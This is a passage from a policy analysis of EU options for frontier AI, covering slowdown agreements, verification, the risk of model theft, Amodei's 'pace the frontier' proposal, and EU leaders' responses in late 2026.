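An offer to pause a model that is eight months behind is worth little to Washington or Beijing. The experts the AI Office consulted thought Europe already had substantial leverage from its market, regulation and industry, none of which depends on a European model. The Centre for Future Generations also proposes that Europe supply technology to verify that others keep an agreement, such as tools that track chips and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. It thinks rivals could trust Europe in this role partly because Europe is outside the contest between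 the United States and China. But the same plan calls for Europe to train sovereign models at frontier scale, which would make it look less neutral.

Another developer also makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach and check. If each of $n$ developers has to be satisfied that the others are complying, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to check, so a seventh developer raises the number from 15 to 21. A trusted inspector would need only seven inspections, but the seventh developer could still refuse to sign. A developer that was behind would have the most reason to refuse, because it would be agreeing to stay behind.

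Each laboratory is also another place from which somebody could steal a model. If each has a chance $p$ of losing its best model in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each laboratory independently had a 5% chance of having its model stolen, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 26% with six laboratories to 30% with seven. A new laboratory that hired quickly in several countries might well be easier to steal from than an established one. But theft becomes a serious concern only if the European model overtakes Chinese open-weight models, because nobody needs to steal a model that is worse than the ones anyone can download. By then the project would need the security of a weapons laboratory.

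### "Pace the frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted outside evaluators inside the laboratories and an exemption from American antitrust law, which competitors may break by agreeing to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Anthropic is among the leaders, so a joint slowdown would help it stay there, although it would also delay its own products.

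Four days later, von der Leyen adopted Amodei's phrase in the speech in which she said Europe need not develop frontier AI itself. She promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", and argued that if the developers themselves wanted to slow down self-improving models, politicians should too. She did not give a date or name any companies. She also wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and early warning.

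Soares and Jahangir collected sceptical reactions. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the directness. But he said that Brussels had yet to draw firm limits, have outsiders assess the strongest models, or explain convincingly how Europe would respond to a system that nobody could prove was still under human control. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), some members of the European Parliament doubted that Europe could set the pace, because most leading developers are elsewhere.

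The Commission could offer the laboratories antitrust approval for an agreement to slow down. They would want this even if they had an American exemption, because the Commission enforces the EU's own competition law and the exemption would not bind it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei asked for became law in Europe in August 2025. But a slowdown would matter most inside the laboratories, where the AI Act is weakest because lawyers dispute whether it covers models that companies are still testing.

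The plan is also hard to reconcile with Europe's wish to catch up. If American developers paused for six months while Mistral carried on, a lag of eight months would shrink to about two. American companies would be unlikely to agree to that, so Europe would have to hold back its own developers as well. Europe would give up little by doing so while they are behind, but it would defeat the purpose of a project to reach the frontier. The two aims are more compatible if EFAI studies new and more reliable methods and leaves the largest training runs to others.

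By early December, the concrete safety measures had come from the AI Office. In an October speech quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and AI that improves itself.

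The EU's leaders held their first long discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Mistral's Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned for years about the dangers of AI, briefed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). None of the leaders quoted in Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) called for a slower pace. Von der Leyen said Europe would need at least €500 billion of investment for technological sovereignty, and Macron wanted faster decisions. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said they would return to the subject in February 2027.
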